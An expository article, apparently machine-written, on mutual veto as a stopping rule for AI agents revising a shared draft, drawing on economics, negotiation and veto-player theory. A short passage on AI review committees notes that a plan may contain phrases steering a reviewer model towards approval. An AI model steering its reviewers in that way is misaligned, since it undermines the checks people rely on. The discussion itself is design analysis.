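# Mutual veto as a stopping rule for deliberation among AI agents

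## How the procedure works and where it comes from

Mutual veto is a decision rule that lets any participant block a change. AI agents can use it to decide when to stop deliberating over a shared draft, which may be a plan, a policy, a piece of code or a single number. Any agent may propose an amendment, and deliberation ends when no agent can find one that all of them accept. The agents may be different language models or copies of one model running with different instructions.

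Mutual veto prevents two agents from overriding a third that has noticed a security hole, as they could under a majority vote. But a mistaken agent can block a change just as easily, and the original text stays in force for as long as the agents disagree. Further details of the procedure determine whether it produces good decisions, gridlock or a result that depends on which draft happened to come first. The procedure has no known founding paper. Most of the relevant theory concerns related processes (legislative vetoes, bargaining, mediation), so deciding which results carry over takes some care.

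### The loop

The reviewers are the participating agents, and the draft is the text or decision currently in force. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. Somebody supplies a first draft. It may come from one of the reviewers, from a person, or from last year's version of the same document.
2. One reviewer, or a neutral mediator, has the turn. This is the proposer, and it offers one amendment.
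3. Each reviewer compares the amended text with the draft and either accepts the change or vetoes it.
4. If nobody vetoes, the amended text becomes the new draft. If anybody does, the old draft stays.
5. The turn passes to the next proposer.
6. The loop stops when the reviewers have no acceptable amendment left to offer.

An amendment is acceptable if no reviewer judges itself worse off and at least one judges itself better off. Without the second condition, two language models could swap "big" for "large" and back again forever, with no reviewer objecting.

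In step 3, a reviewer judges only whether the amended text is at least as good as the text it would replace, not whether it is good. Much of the confusion about stopping comes from forgetting this.

### Three ways to stop

A designer who wants the agents to "go on until they agree" could mean any of three rules.

One rule stops the loop when everyone approves the draft. Each reviewer judges it by their own standard, such as "I would sign this". Another rule stops the loop when no acceptable amendment exists. This compares the draft with every possible alternative, so the draft can pass even if no reviewer would sign it.

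Suppose two reviewers are editing the paragraph of a release note that discloses a known fault. They disagree only about its length: one wants it removed and the other wants a full page. The draft has three vague sentences. Both reviewers rate it 3 out of 10, and neither would approve anything below 6. Any change in length would please one reviewer and annoy the other, so no amendment is acceptable to both. The loop therefore stops even though both dislike the draft, whereas a loop that required their approval would never end.

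The two rules can also give different results in the other direction. Suppose both reviewers rate the paragraph 7, but it gives the wrong date for the repair. Everyone approves, so a loop that stops at approval ends without correcting the date, even though both reviewers would prefer the corrected version.

The remaining rule, the one that computers can run, is to stop when nobody has found an acceptable amendment after a set number of tries. How far this falls short of a full search depends on how many alternatives there are. Korhonen, Oretskin and colleagues (1995), in *The Impact of a Biased Starting Position in a Single Negotiation Text*, gave pairs of students in Helsinki a simulated labour dispute with four issues and five possible settlements of each, which makes 625 packages. Showing that no acceptable amendment exists means comparing the draft with the other 624, which a program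 that knows both sides' preferences can do at once. Prose has no such list of alternatives, because there is always another way to rewrite a paragraph. A loop that edits prose therefore ends after a set number of failed attempts or when somebody judges that further attempts are pointless. Whether it stops depends on the search as well as the draft, so twenty failures by a proposer that keeps rewording the same sentence are weak evidence that nothing better exists.

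The procedure stops at a draft when the reviewers find no acceptable amendment to it. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on how thoroughly they looked.

### Utility, ideal points and the testing-weeks example

Economists describe a reviewer's preferences with a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the reviewer likes better. Only the order of these numbers matters for a veto. A reviewer that rates the draft 3 accepts an amendment it rates 4, just as it would accept one it rates 300. The procedure doesn't require weighing one reviewer's gain against another's loss, since any loss is grounds for a veto. A reviewer's ideal point is the outcome it would choose if it decided alone.

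The default is what happens if the reviewers adopt nothing. People often confuse it with the draft, and the two do coincide when a panel is amending a rule already in force, since failure to agree leaves that rule in force. But suppose a panel is working on a new plan for a product release, and the contract says that the product ships on Monday if no plan is agreed. The draft is then the proposed plan, and the default is shipping on Monday without an agreed plan. A reviewer that dislikes the plan may still prefer it to the default, and may therefore accept a plan it would otherwise refuse.

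A draft is Pareto optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no change can improve it for one reviewer without making it worse for another. The Pareto set is the set of all such drafts. The three vague sentences were Pareto optimal even though both reviewers disliked them, while the release note with the wrong date was not. A Pareto optimal outcome can also be unfair. If two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time and each wants as much as possible, giving all 100 to one of them is Pareto optimal. Definitions vary slightly. Korhonen and colleagues call an outcome Pareto optimal when no other outcome is better for both parties. This test is weaker because an outcome can pass it even if a change would help one party and leave the other indifferent.

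A small invented case puts numbers on these ideas. Three reviewers must settle how many weeks an AI tool spends in testing before release. Reviewer A wants the tool in users' hands soon and has its ideal at 4 weeks. Reviewer B's ideal is 8 weeks. Reviewer C worries about rare failures and would choose 14. Each judges a number purely by its distance from its own ideal, so that the utility of x weeks to a reviewer with ideal point i is

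u(x) = −|x − i|.

At 10 weeks, A is 6 weeks from its ideal, B is 2 and C is 4, so their utilities are −6, −2 and −4. A reviewer loses the same utility at two weeks below its ideal as at two weeks above it. This keeps the arithmetic simple, though a real safety reviewer would probably not weigh the two equally.

### From tax votes to committees of agents

A classic statement of the idea that every party should have a veto comes from public finance. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell asked how a parliament could tax people without making anyone pay more for services than those services were worth to them. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) describes his procedure in three steps: every new expenditure comes with a plan to finance it, parliament votes on both as one package, and the package needs unanimous or nearly unanimous approval, so that each participant holds a veto.

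Wicksell concluded from this that if a project is worth more than it costs, some way of dividing the cost will win the approval of all parties. In the passage that Thomas (2023) quotes in *Knut Wicksell*, he argues that their failure to find one is the only possible proof that the project was not worth having. But the failure proves something only if the search was thorough and the parties were honest about what the project was worth to them. Wicksell recognized part of this problem. Thomas lists obstruction by a minority with veto power among the sources of injustice that worried him, and Filoso describes a retreat from strict unanimity to large majorities such as three quarters or seven eighths.

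Filoso also points out that Wicksell thought consent produces just results only where people start from a just distribution of property, a condition that later users of the idea tended to drop. Unanimity cannot create that distribution, because those who would lose from it will refuse. The first draft in a drafting loop raises the same problem, because it favours someone who has a veto.

The American economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) gave the veto its modern defence in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They argue that an outside observer can be sure a change raises total welfare only if everyone affected agrees to it, since otherwise the observer must weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Under any rule short of unanimity, a majority can make a minority worse off without compensating it. A rational person would therefore always want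 unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort. Buchanan and Tullock consider the time and effort spent bargaining the only good reason to accept a weaker rule.

Their argument relies on compensation. If a factory's smoke damages nearby houses, the factory's owners would veto a simple ban on smoke. But a package that taxes the householders and pays the factory to install a filter can pass if the clean air is worth more than the filter costs. How much a group can do under mutual veto therefore depends on what an amendment may contain. Agents have more room to reach agreement when they can trade a concession in one clause for a gain in another than when they are arguing over a single number.

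Rae (1975), a political scientist at Yale, traced the ideal of consensual decision from John Locke through Wicksell to Buchanan and Tullock. He argued that it is logically unattainable because nobody can escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. A similar problem arises in the drafting loop when one veto keeps the old draft in place, because the reviewers who wanted to change it are left with a text they did not consent to.

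The procedure takes its veto from economics and its shared draft from mediation. The draft comes from the single negotiating text, a method that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described in 1982. As Korhonen and colleagues explain, a mediator writes one complete package, instead of the two sides trading proposals, and tells them that it is not meant as the final agreement. They criticise it, the mediator writes a new version that is better for both, and they criticise that version too. Raiffa suspected that the starting text considerably affects the final one, and the experiments with students supported this.

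In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, Raiffa describes a negotiation he took part in, over the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which representatives of twelve countries on both sides of the Cold War founded in 1972. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman combined their separate proposals into one working text, full of boilerplate and unresolved points, and the negotiators revised it towards their preferences until all could accept it. They needed a vote only on the location. No representative was completely happy with the result, but each country judged the charter better than the default, which was no agreement. The case also shows that a small objection can hold up such a process. The negotiators had used the phrase "modern societies" because nobody knew what it meant. Just before the signing, a French legal specialist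 asked what it meant, which delayed the process by three months.

The best-known use of the method is the 1978 Camp David negotiation between Egypt and Israel. Simmons's *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text* credits the invention to Fisher, a Harvard negotiation scholar, though others credit the lawyer Louis Sohn. President Carter's team carried a draft back and forth between the two leaders for thirteen days, through twenty-three versions. Carter then stopped the revisions because he judged that the text could not get any better, and he asked each side for a yes or a no. Nobody established whether a twenty-fourth version could have pleased both sides more.

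Groups without mediators or theorists developed a similar procedure. Quaker meetings have long worked towards decisions that the whole meeting can unite behind, and activist movements of the 1960s and 1970s adapted the practice. Mary King, an early member of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee in the American civil rights movement, remembered it as "discussing a matter and reformulating it until no objections remained", which is nearly the same as the loop. The committee gave it up later in the 1960s, when pressure from inside and outside pushed it towards a hierarchy. Many groups that kept the practice soften the veto by letting a member stand aside, or record a disagreement without blocking the decision.

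The idea reached AI when programmers began to build agents out of language models. One proposal on AI safety forums was internal review, in which the program calls a fresh copy of a language model before an agent acts on a plan and asks it how the plan might fail or what its worst side effect could be. The fresh copy took no part in the planning, so only the wording of the plan can have swayed it. The economic argument for the proposal is that developers want to check whether plans will work anyway, and also checking whether they are safe costs little more. However, the plan may contain phrases that steer the reviewer towards approval, the reviewer may share the planner's blind spots, and developers will be tempted to weaken a reviewer that vetoes too much.

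Another forum proposal defines the vetoes mathematically. A three-member committee defaults to a safe but useless null action. The planner gains only if some plan goes ahead. The "wanter" scores 1 if the plan runs and hits a target, 0 if it runs and misses, and a fixed amount w if the committee does nothing. The "unwanter" scores 0 if the plan runs and hits the target, 1 if it runs and misses, and 1 − n if the committee does nothing. If the plan has probability p of hitting the target, the wanter expects a score of p from it and signs only if p > w. The unwanter expects 1 − p and signs only if 1 − p > 1 − n, or p < n. A plan therefore passes only if w < p < n. With w = 0.6 and n = 0.8, the committee rejects both a plan with a 50 percent chance of success and one with a 95 percent chance.

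The hope was to build a mild optimiser, a system that does not pursue its goal regardless of the consequences. However, much of the safety comes from the default, which is to do nothing. A veto is harmless here only because that default is harmless. The committee also judges a finished plan rather than a draft that its members improve from round to round.

*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does have such a draft. In each of ten rounds, the agents exchange messages, make proposals and vote, and the group's previous decision is always among the candidates. One of the six voting rules compared is unanimity, which resembles mutual veto except that each agent picks a single favourite from the whole list, and an option wins only if every agent picks it. If two proposals are both better for everyone than the previous decision, but two agents pick one and the third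 picks the other, neither passes. Either would have passed if the agents had compared it with the previous decision alone. In trials where three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the time, divided up goods, the group kept its old allocation in 93 percent of rounds under unanimity, against 61 to 71 percent under the other five rules. Split votes may account for some of those unchanged rounds, so the 93 percent figure is a poor guide to how often mutual veto would leave the draft unchanged.

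## What is guaranteed when the process stops

Mutual veto guarantees that the loop stops at a draft exactly when that draft is Pareto optimal, but only under three conditions. Proposers must be able to offer every possible alternative as an amendment. Reviewers must judge truthfully, accepting a change whenever it leaves them no worse off and vetoing it otherwise. Their preferences must also stay the same throughout.

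### The stopping theorem

If the draft is Pareto optimal, any amendment that makes one reviewer better off makes another worse off, and that reviewer vetoes it. An amendment that makes nobody better off is by definition not acceptable. So no acceptable amendment exists, and the loop stops.

Suppose the draft is not Pareto optimal. Then some alternative is better for at least one reviewer and worse for none. Proposers can offer it and nobody has a reason to veto it, so the loop cannot stop at this draft.

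In the testing-weeks example, where the ideal points are 4, 8 and 14 weeks, the process can stop at any number from 4 to 14. Within that range A vetoes any increase and C vetoes any decrease. Above 14 everybody wants fewer weeks, and below 4 everybody wants more.

The proof is short because the definition of an acceptable amendment nearly repeats the definition of Pareto optimality. Almost all the difficulty lies in the conditions, and small departures from them change what is guaranteed. A cautious reviewer, for example, might veto every change that doesn't benefit it, to avoid disturbing a text that works. If one reviewer wants to correct a wrong date, a cautious colleague with no interest in dates vetoes the correction and the error stays. With such reviewers, the loop stops at any draft that no amendment improves for everyone at once, which is the weaker test that Korhonen and colleagues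 used.

### Cycles and endless progress

The theorem identifies the possible stopping points but leaves open whether the loop ever reaches one. It might go round in circles, for instance. To rule this out, add up the reviewers' utilities for a draft x:

S(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x).

An accepted amendment lowers no reviewer's score for the draft and raises at least one, so the sum of the scores, S, rises every time. The loop therefore can't return to an earlier draft, because that draft would have the same S as before. This argument works with any scores that preserve each reviewer's order of preference.

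Majority voting, by contrast, can return a group to a point it has already left. In *Stopping rules for majority voting* (Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues, 2018), 49 groups of five students each chose a point on a plane by repeated majority votes. Each student earned more the closer the group's final point was to that student's ideal point. One group moved from (30, 70) to (51, 87) and then straight back.

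If the number of alternatives is finite and there are no cycles, the loop must end. The labour dispute with 625 packages allows at most 624 accepted amendments, since each package can be the draft only once. A proposer that works through the list systematically never has to compare the same two packages twice, so it needs at most 195,000 comparisons.

With infinitely many alternatives, the loop can keep improving the draft for ever without reaching one that can't be improved. Suppose the draft in the testing example is 16 weeks, and proposers cut it by half a week, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. All three reviewers accept every cut, because they all prefer fewer weeks, down to 14. But the cuts add up to only one week, so the draft approaches 15 weeks and never gets below it, although everybody would rather have 14. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the loop never stops.

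Requiring a minimum gain limits the number of amendments that can pass. Suppose each reviewer's utility ranges from 0 for its worst alternative to 1 for its best, and an amendment passes only if some reviewer gains at least e and nobody loses. With n reviewers, the sum of their utilities lies between 0 and n, and each accepted amendment raises it by at least e. The process can therefore accept at most n/e amendments, which is 500 for five reviewers and e = 0.01.

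Requiring a minimum gain means the loop may stop slightly short of a Pareto optimal draft. Suppose gains are measured in weeks and at least one agent must gain a week or more. An amendment from 16 weeks to 14.4 passes easily. From 14.4, however, C accepts nothing below 13.6, so A and B can gain at most 0.8 of a week, and the loop stops even though all three prefer 14 to 14.4. Reviewers must also judge how much better one text is than another, whereas a bare veto requires them only to say which is better. A small difference in a language model's scores, such as 0.62 rather than 0.61, may mean very little.

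### When nobody finds an amendment

The bound of 500 counts only accepted amendments, not the failed attempts between them. If the loop stops after 300 failures in a row, five reviewers with e = 0.01 could in the worst case have to review 150,300 proposals. Designers will want to allow far fewer, and then the loop may stop because the search failed to find an acceptable amendment.

Suppose that a share p of the amendments a proposer tries would be acceptable, and that the tries are independent of one another. The probability that k tries in a row all fail is

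(1 − p)ᵏ.

If p, the chance that a try succeeds, is 1 percent, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.37, and of 300 in a row, 0.05. A hundred failures are therefore weak evidence that no amendment was missed. Someone who initially thought p was equally likely to be 1 percent or zero should still put the chance of a missed amendment at 27 percent after 100 failures and about 5 percent after 300. Tries by a language model are rarely independent, so 300 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tries.

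How much a missed amendment matters depends on the problem. If a proposer picks a number of testing weeks at random between 0 and 20, and the draft says 14.1, an amendment passes only if it lies between 13.9 and 14.1, which is 1 percent of the range. The search will often fail, but little is lost because 14.1 is close to 14. In prose, an amendment that is rarely proposed can be worth a great deal. For example, a wrong date may occupy one line in a long document, and a proposer that edits lines at random will seldom edit that line.

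The outcome can also depend on who has the power to end deliberation. In their majority-rule experiment, Dougherty and colleagues compared a majority vote to adjourn, a 15-minute limit, and a rule that let one member alone decide when to end. In one arrangement of ideal points, groups finished on average 80.0 units from that member's ideal when the member controlled the ending, compared with 134.9 with a vote to adjourn and 131.7 with a time limit. One such member proposed her own ideal point and ended the session as soon as it passed. This makes sense under majority rule, because the next vote may undo the gain. The power to stop should be worth much less under mutual veto, because a truthful reviewer can block any later loss and so loses only time in another round.

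### Reviewers that err or change their minds

Errors in the reviewers' verdicts undermine the guarantee in two ways. First, a mistaken veto can make the loop stop too early. If five reviewers each misjudge an amendment 10 percent of the time, independently, an amendment that benefits all five passes only 59 percent of the time, because a single error blocks it. A majority vote would pass it 99 percent of the time. Second, a mistaken acceptance can lower the sum S, and then the proofs that the loop cannot cycle and must end no longer apply. Mistaken acceptances are less common. With the same error rate, an amendment that helps four reviewers and harms the fifth passes under mutual veto 7 percent of the time, when the fifth fails to notice the harm and the others judge correctly. A majority vote would pass it about 95 percent of the time.

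*The Value of Formalism* (Dougherty, Edward and Ragan, 2013) studies voters of this kind. A voter's true gain from a proposal is u, but the voter perceives u + e, where e is a random error (unrelated to the minimum gain above), and votes yes if the perceived gain is positive. In one example, group members gain 0.3 on average from a tax rule but misjudge it by −0.4 on average, so they expect to lose 0.1 and tend to vote against their own interest. In one simulated case, voting rules near unanimity fail to pass proposals that would benefit everyone, because a few voters' errors have more effect under such rules.

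Preferences can also shift during deliberation. A reviewer might want more detail whenever the draft is short and less whenever it is long. If the others are indifferent, it can keep getting a paragraph added in one round and deleted in the next indefinitely. No fixed utility function describes this reviewer's preferences, so the sum S is undefined.

Language models can revise their judgments when they see each other's reasoning. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions, exchanged answers and reasons, and answered again. On a general-knowledge test, Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, changed its answer on 64 of 100 questions, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons at length before answering, changed 1 of 100 answers on the same test and 10 of 90 on competition mathematics. These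 agents were looking for correct answers and had no vetoes, but if a good argument can change a reviewer's mind this often, the reviewer may accept an amendment in round six that it vetoed in round two.

Ruan and colleagues address this with a stability horizon, which requires agreement to last for a set number of rounds before the system commits to an answer. A drafting loop could apply a similar check by offering the rejected amendments again after the last time a reviewer changes its mind. Otherwise, the loop may stop because of vetoes that no reviewer would still cast.

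A reviewer may also care about how an amendment came about. In one of the student groups, a proposer waited until the 15 minutes had almost run out and then proposed his own ideal point. It would have given three of the other four members at least 32 more points than the existing position. Two of those three voted against it, and so did the fourth, so the group ended where it had started. One of them called the idea of letting the proposer win "utterly repulsive". The theorem doesn't cover people who value the same outcome differently depending on who proposed it and how.

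### Unanimity and majority rule compared

If Buchanan and Tullock are right that the difficulty of reaching agreement is the only drawback of unanimity, then unanimity should lead to a Pareto optimal outcome more reliably than other rules. *Veto games* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1998) supports this with a formal model similar to the drafting loop. Players take turns proposing a policy, anyone can veto it, and an accepted proposal becomes the starting point for the next round. Players also care about future rounds, though they may discount them. The model has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own, where the first proposer offers a Pareto optimal policy that leaves nobody worse off than before and everyone accepts it at once.

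That proposer must know what each of the others would settle for. Chen and Ordeshook also acknowledge that many other strategies are possible, so they haven't shown that play must end this way.

*A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto* (Dougherty and Edward, 2005) drops the assumption that proposers are clever. Its voters have ideal points along a single line, as in the testing example. Majority rule is almost always better than unanimity at selecting Pareto optimal alternatives when proposals are random, and at least as good when voters propose their own ideal points.

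The testing example shows why. The draft is again 16 weeks, and a proposer picks numbers at random between 0 and 20. Under mutual veto, C refuses anything below 12, because that would be further from its ideal of 14 than 16 is. Amendments between 12 and 16 pass, and half of these are Pareto optimal, so the first try has a 10 percent chance of reaching a Pareto optimal draft. If the draft moves only to 15, then only amendments between 13 and 15 pass, and the next try is even less likely to succeed. Under majority rule, A and B can overrule C, so anything between 0 and 16 passes, and the first try has a 50 percent chance of success.

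| Rule | Random proposals tried | Chance that the draft is Pareto optimal | Chance that it is also no worse than 16 weeks for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual veto | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Majority | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Mutual veto | 10 | 55% | 55% |
| Majority | 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

After ten proposals, majority rule does far better by the Pareto standard but far worse by the standard in the last column. It has moved the draft towards B's ideal of 8 weeks, which C likes less than the original 16. A group that wants a veto to protect its members would hardly count this as a success.

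Better proposers don't necessarily restore unanimity's advantage. Dougherty and colleagues summarise a later theorem by Dougherty and Edward, which covers voters who know each other's preferences, propose and vote strategically, know which round is the last, and vote yes when indifferent. With such voters, every threshold from a simple majority up to unanimity leads to a Pareto optimal outcome. The basic reason is that a final proposer has no reason to make an offer when an alternative would be better for everyone, since it could propose the alternative, keep the same votes and do better itself.

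Experiments with people have also favoured majority rule. *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule* (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2014) tested the competing claims in the laboratory with groups choosing points in two dimensions. Majority-rule groups entered the Pareto set more quickly than unanimity groups, left it at the same rate, and were more likely to be in it at the end. The equal rate of leaving is surprising, because in theory a group under unanimity can leave the Pareto set only if somebody votes for a proposal that makes them worse off. A conference paper of the same title (Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues, 2009) reported that complete information about the game didn't change the main result, and that proposers in the final round did not behave as a rational proposer would. The proposers' behaviour weakens the strategic theorem as a description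 of people, but it doesn't show whether the theorem describes language models any better.

Requiring unanimity is a bigger disadvantage in larger groups. If each reviewer independently has a one-half chance of finding a random proposal suitable, all five reviewers in a group will find it suitable once in 32 tries, and all twenty in a larger group about once in a million. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models committees that face randomly generated proposals. In the model, unanimity causes excessive delay in large committees, while a threshold that is too low lets poor proposals through.

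These comparisons all depend on a limited number of rounds. With unlimited search and truthful reviewers, a process governed by mutual veto never leaves the Pareto set once it has entered, and the stopping theorem holds. A panel of agents that can make thousands of well-aimed proposals comes closer to these conditions than five students with 15 minutes, but a panel that stops after ten tries does not.

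### Why Pareto optimality is a weak standard

A draft can be Pareto optimal without being particularly good, and the test gets easier to pass as reviewers are added, because a draft fails only if every reviewer prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose each reviewer ranks the 625 packages of the labour dispute in an independent random order. On average, about 7 packages are Pareto optimal with two reviewers, and about 125, or one in five, with five reviewers.

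*An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) reports an experiment in which 17 groups of five people played nine rounds each, choosing a point on a grid after deciding how many votes a proposal would need. Every point that anyone proposed was Pareto optimal. Even a proposer's own ideal point qualified, because any move away from it would have harmed the proposer. Average earnings nevertheless fell as groups required more votes, partly because the experimenters charged a fee for each vote that a proposer collected. The Pareto standard therefore could not distinguish the groups' choices, although participants earned different amounts.

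A Pareto optimal draft isn't necessarily better than one that fails the test. In the testing example, 14 weeks is Pareto optimal and 3.5 weeks is not, since all three reviewers prefer 4 to 3.5. Yet two of the three would prefer 3.5 to 14, and the reviewers' distances from their ideal points add up to 15.5 weeks at 3.5, compared with 16 at 14. Pareto optimality doesn't specify how to weigh one reviewer's interests against another's. Chen and Ordeshook accordingly find that a Pareto optimal starting position can last indefinitely, however unfair the players think it is.

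Pareto optimality also depends on which alternatives the group considers. Chen and Ordeshook examine players who take turns getting their ideal policy. In one example the ideal points are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3.46), each player's utility falls with the square of the policy's distance from its ideal point, and player 1, who goes first, cares almost only about the present round. Holding the policy at (−1.4, 0.2) forever is Pareto optimal among fixed policies. But by Chen and Ordeshook's figures all three players would rather rotate, because player 1 gets its ideal point immediately and the other two, who are more patient, get theirs soon after. A drafting loop that considers only fixed policies would stop at (−1.4, 0.2) and miss an arrangement that everyone prefers.

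## How the starting draft and the number of vetoes limit change

In the testing-weeks example, the loop can stop anywhere from 4 to 14 weeks, but the reviewers can't reach all of those numbers from every first draft. If they start at 16 weeks, they will never get down to 11, because C, whose ideal is 14, would rather keep 16. George Tsebelis, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a theory of legislation on such limits. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. Examples include a president with a veto, each party in a coalition government, and every reviewer in the drafting loop.

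Tsebelis wanted to explain why some countries change their laws easily and others hardly at all. The core of his theory is geometric, so it also applies to AI agents, in any loop whose reviewers judge truthfully and have fixed preferences.

### The acceptance set

The acceptance set, which political scientists call the winset, contains every alternative that all the reviewers would accept in place of the draft. You can find it by listing what each reviewer would accept and keeping only the alternatives that appear on every list.

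For the draft of 16 weeks, this gives a range of 12 to 16, since C refuses anything lower. Later amendments can't leave this range, because C never accepts a loss and so stays within 2 weeks of its ideal. The loop can stop only between 4 and 14, so the result must lie between 12 and 14.

If the first draft is 1 week, reviewer A limits the change. That draft is 3 weeks from A's ideal, so A accepts nothing above 7 weeks, and the result lies between 4 and 7. The same reviewers with the same preferences therefore finish at least five weeks apart, depending on which draft came first. A first draft of 10 weeks does not change, because it is already a stopping point.

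More generally, if the draft q is above every ideal point, the acceptance set runs from 2m − q to q, where m is the highest ideal point. If q is below every ideal point, the set runs from q to 2l − q, where l is the lowest. If q lies between the lowest and highest ideal points, no amendment is acceptable, so whoever writes a first draft between 4 and 14 weeks decides the result.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, applies the same reasoning to government budgets. He argues that veto players keep deficits roughly where they already are, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Many economists held instead that more veto players lead to higher deficits, because each demands a share of the spending. Tsebelis declines to say whether having many vetoes is good, because that depends on whether one likes the existing policy.

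### What an added reviewer changes

Adding a veto player can shrink the acceptance set but never enlarge it, because the new player can only remove alternatives that the others already accept. This holds for any number of issues and any kind of preference.

Suppose a fourth reviewer, D, joins the panel with an ideal of 15 weeks. If the starting draft is 16 weeks, D accepts nothing below 14, so the result now lies between 14 and 15. If the starting draft is 1 week, D makes no difference, because it would accept anything up to 29 and A refuses to go above 7. If D's ideal is 9 weeks instead, D makes no difference with either draft.

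| First draft | Ideal points | All reviewers accept | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4, 8, 14 | 12 to 16 | 12 to 14 |
| 1 | 4, 8, 14 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| 10 | 4, 8, 14 | only the draft | 10 |
| 16 | 4, 8, 14, 15 | 14 to 16 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 | 4, 8, 14, 15 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 |
| 16 | 4, 8, 9, 14 | 12 to 16 | 12 to 14 |

Tsebelis calls the last case absorption. In a simple version of the rule, from his 1995 article, two veto players with identical positions count as one. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he proves more generally that a new veto player changes nothing if its ideal point lies in the Pareto set of the existing players.

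The proof assumes that reviewers judge every alternative by its straight-line distance from their ideal point. Suppose the existing reviewers all prefer an amendment X to the draft Q, but the newcomer prefers Q. The line that cuts the segment from Q to X in half at right angles separates the ideal points closer to X from those closer to Q. The existing reviewers' ideal points are therefore all on one side and the newcomer's is on the other, so the newcomer's can't lie among theirs. This contradicts the assumption that it was in their Pareto set.

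In France, for example, government ordinances need the president's signature. This requirement makes no difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

Under the absorption rule, the number of reviewers on a panel is a poor guide to how hard its drafts are to change. Five copies of a language model with identical preferences count as one veto player if they make no mistakes. But an absorbed reviewer that makes mistakes can still block a good amendment by misjudging it. Absorption can also fail when a reviewer cares about more than a draft's distance from its ideal. Suppose a newcomer's ideal is 13 weeks, but it regards each week below 13 as four times as bad as each week above. It would refuse to move from a draft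 of 16 to anything below 12.25, even though its ideal lies inside the others' Pareto set.

The distance between veto players also affects how much a draft can change. With the draft at 16, moving C's ideal from 12 to 14 shrinks the acceptance set from 8–16 to 12–16, and moving it to 16 leaves no acceptable amendment. The outcome also depends on where the draft starts. Reviewers with ideals of 9.5 and 10.5 weeks would between them block every change to a draft of 10, while reviewers with ideals of 4 and 14 would both accept cutting a draft of 30 by half. This is why Tsebelis claims only that having a few veto players may allow large changes.

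Larger panels do tend to freeze more first drafts. Suppose the draft and the ideal points of n reviewers fall at random on the same line. The draft is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order, and it can change only if it comes first or last. The chance that it is frozen is therefore

(n − 1)/(n + 1),

which is one third for two reviewers, two thirds for five and about 90 percent for twenty.

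The European Union's treaties, which only a unanimous decision can change, may be a real case of a frozen draft. König and Finke (2007) think it reasonable to assume that the Treaty of Nice lay in the Pareto set of the then fifteen member states, so that any change would have left at least one of them worse off. They describe the Pareto set for twenty-five states as larger.

### Evidence from parliaments

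The theory's best-known test is Tsebelis's 1999 article *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, which predicted that governments would pass fewer significant laws if they contained more parties and the parties were further apart. Tsebelis examined labour laws on working time and working conditions and found the predicted pattern. His 2002 book adds that countries with many veto players passed more laws in total, most of them minor. This fits the theory, because a small acceptance set leaves room only for small changes.

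In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, the political scientist Steffen Ganghof (2003) questions the link between divided government and fewer labour laws. He points out that the most divided government passed on average only about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The link also depends on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and isn't statistically significant without them. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

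Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' placement of parties on a left–right scale, which is a crude guide to what a party wants from a particular labour law. If the prediction had failed, researchers would probably have blamed the scale. Tsebelis is not known to have replied directly. *Constraining Ministerial Power* does support the general claim, using different data. It examines unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 industrial countries between 1973 and 2000, and concludes that veto players limit ministers' ability to pursue their parties' aims.

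Tsebelis did answer an earlier challenge. In 1991 the political scientist David Mayhew found that the United States passed about as many significant laws when one party controlled Congress and the presidency as when control was divided, even though divided control should have made legislation harder. Tsebelis replies that the minority party had something close to a veto even when the other party controlled both, because 60 of the 100 senators must agree to end a filibuster. That may well be right, but he supplied the explanation after seeing the result. Ganghof warns that in case studies, a researcher with enough freedom to choose who counts as a veto player can explain almost anything.

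An informal agreement made unanimity the norm among the European Union's governments until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis credits the new rule with the completion of the single market within five years. This before-and-after comparison probably overstates the rule's effect, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the legislation.

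Vetoes may also stop mattering when the players' views converge. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, and one comparative study found smaller cuts in countries with more veto players. Ganghof disputes this, arguing that finance ministers of all parties came to believe that high rates no longer served their purposes, so additional veto players had little to object to. Australia made large cuts even though its Senate could have blocked them.

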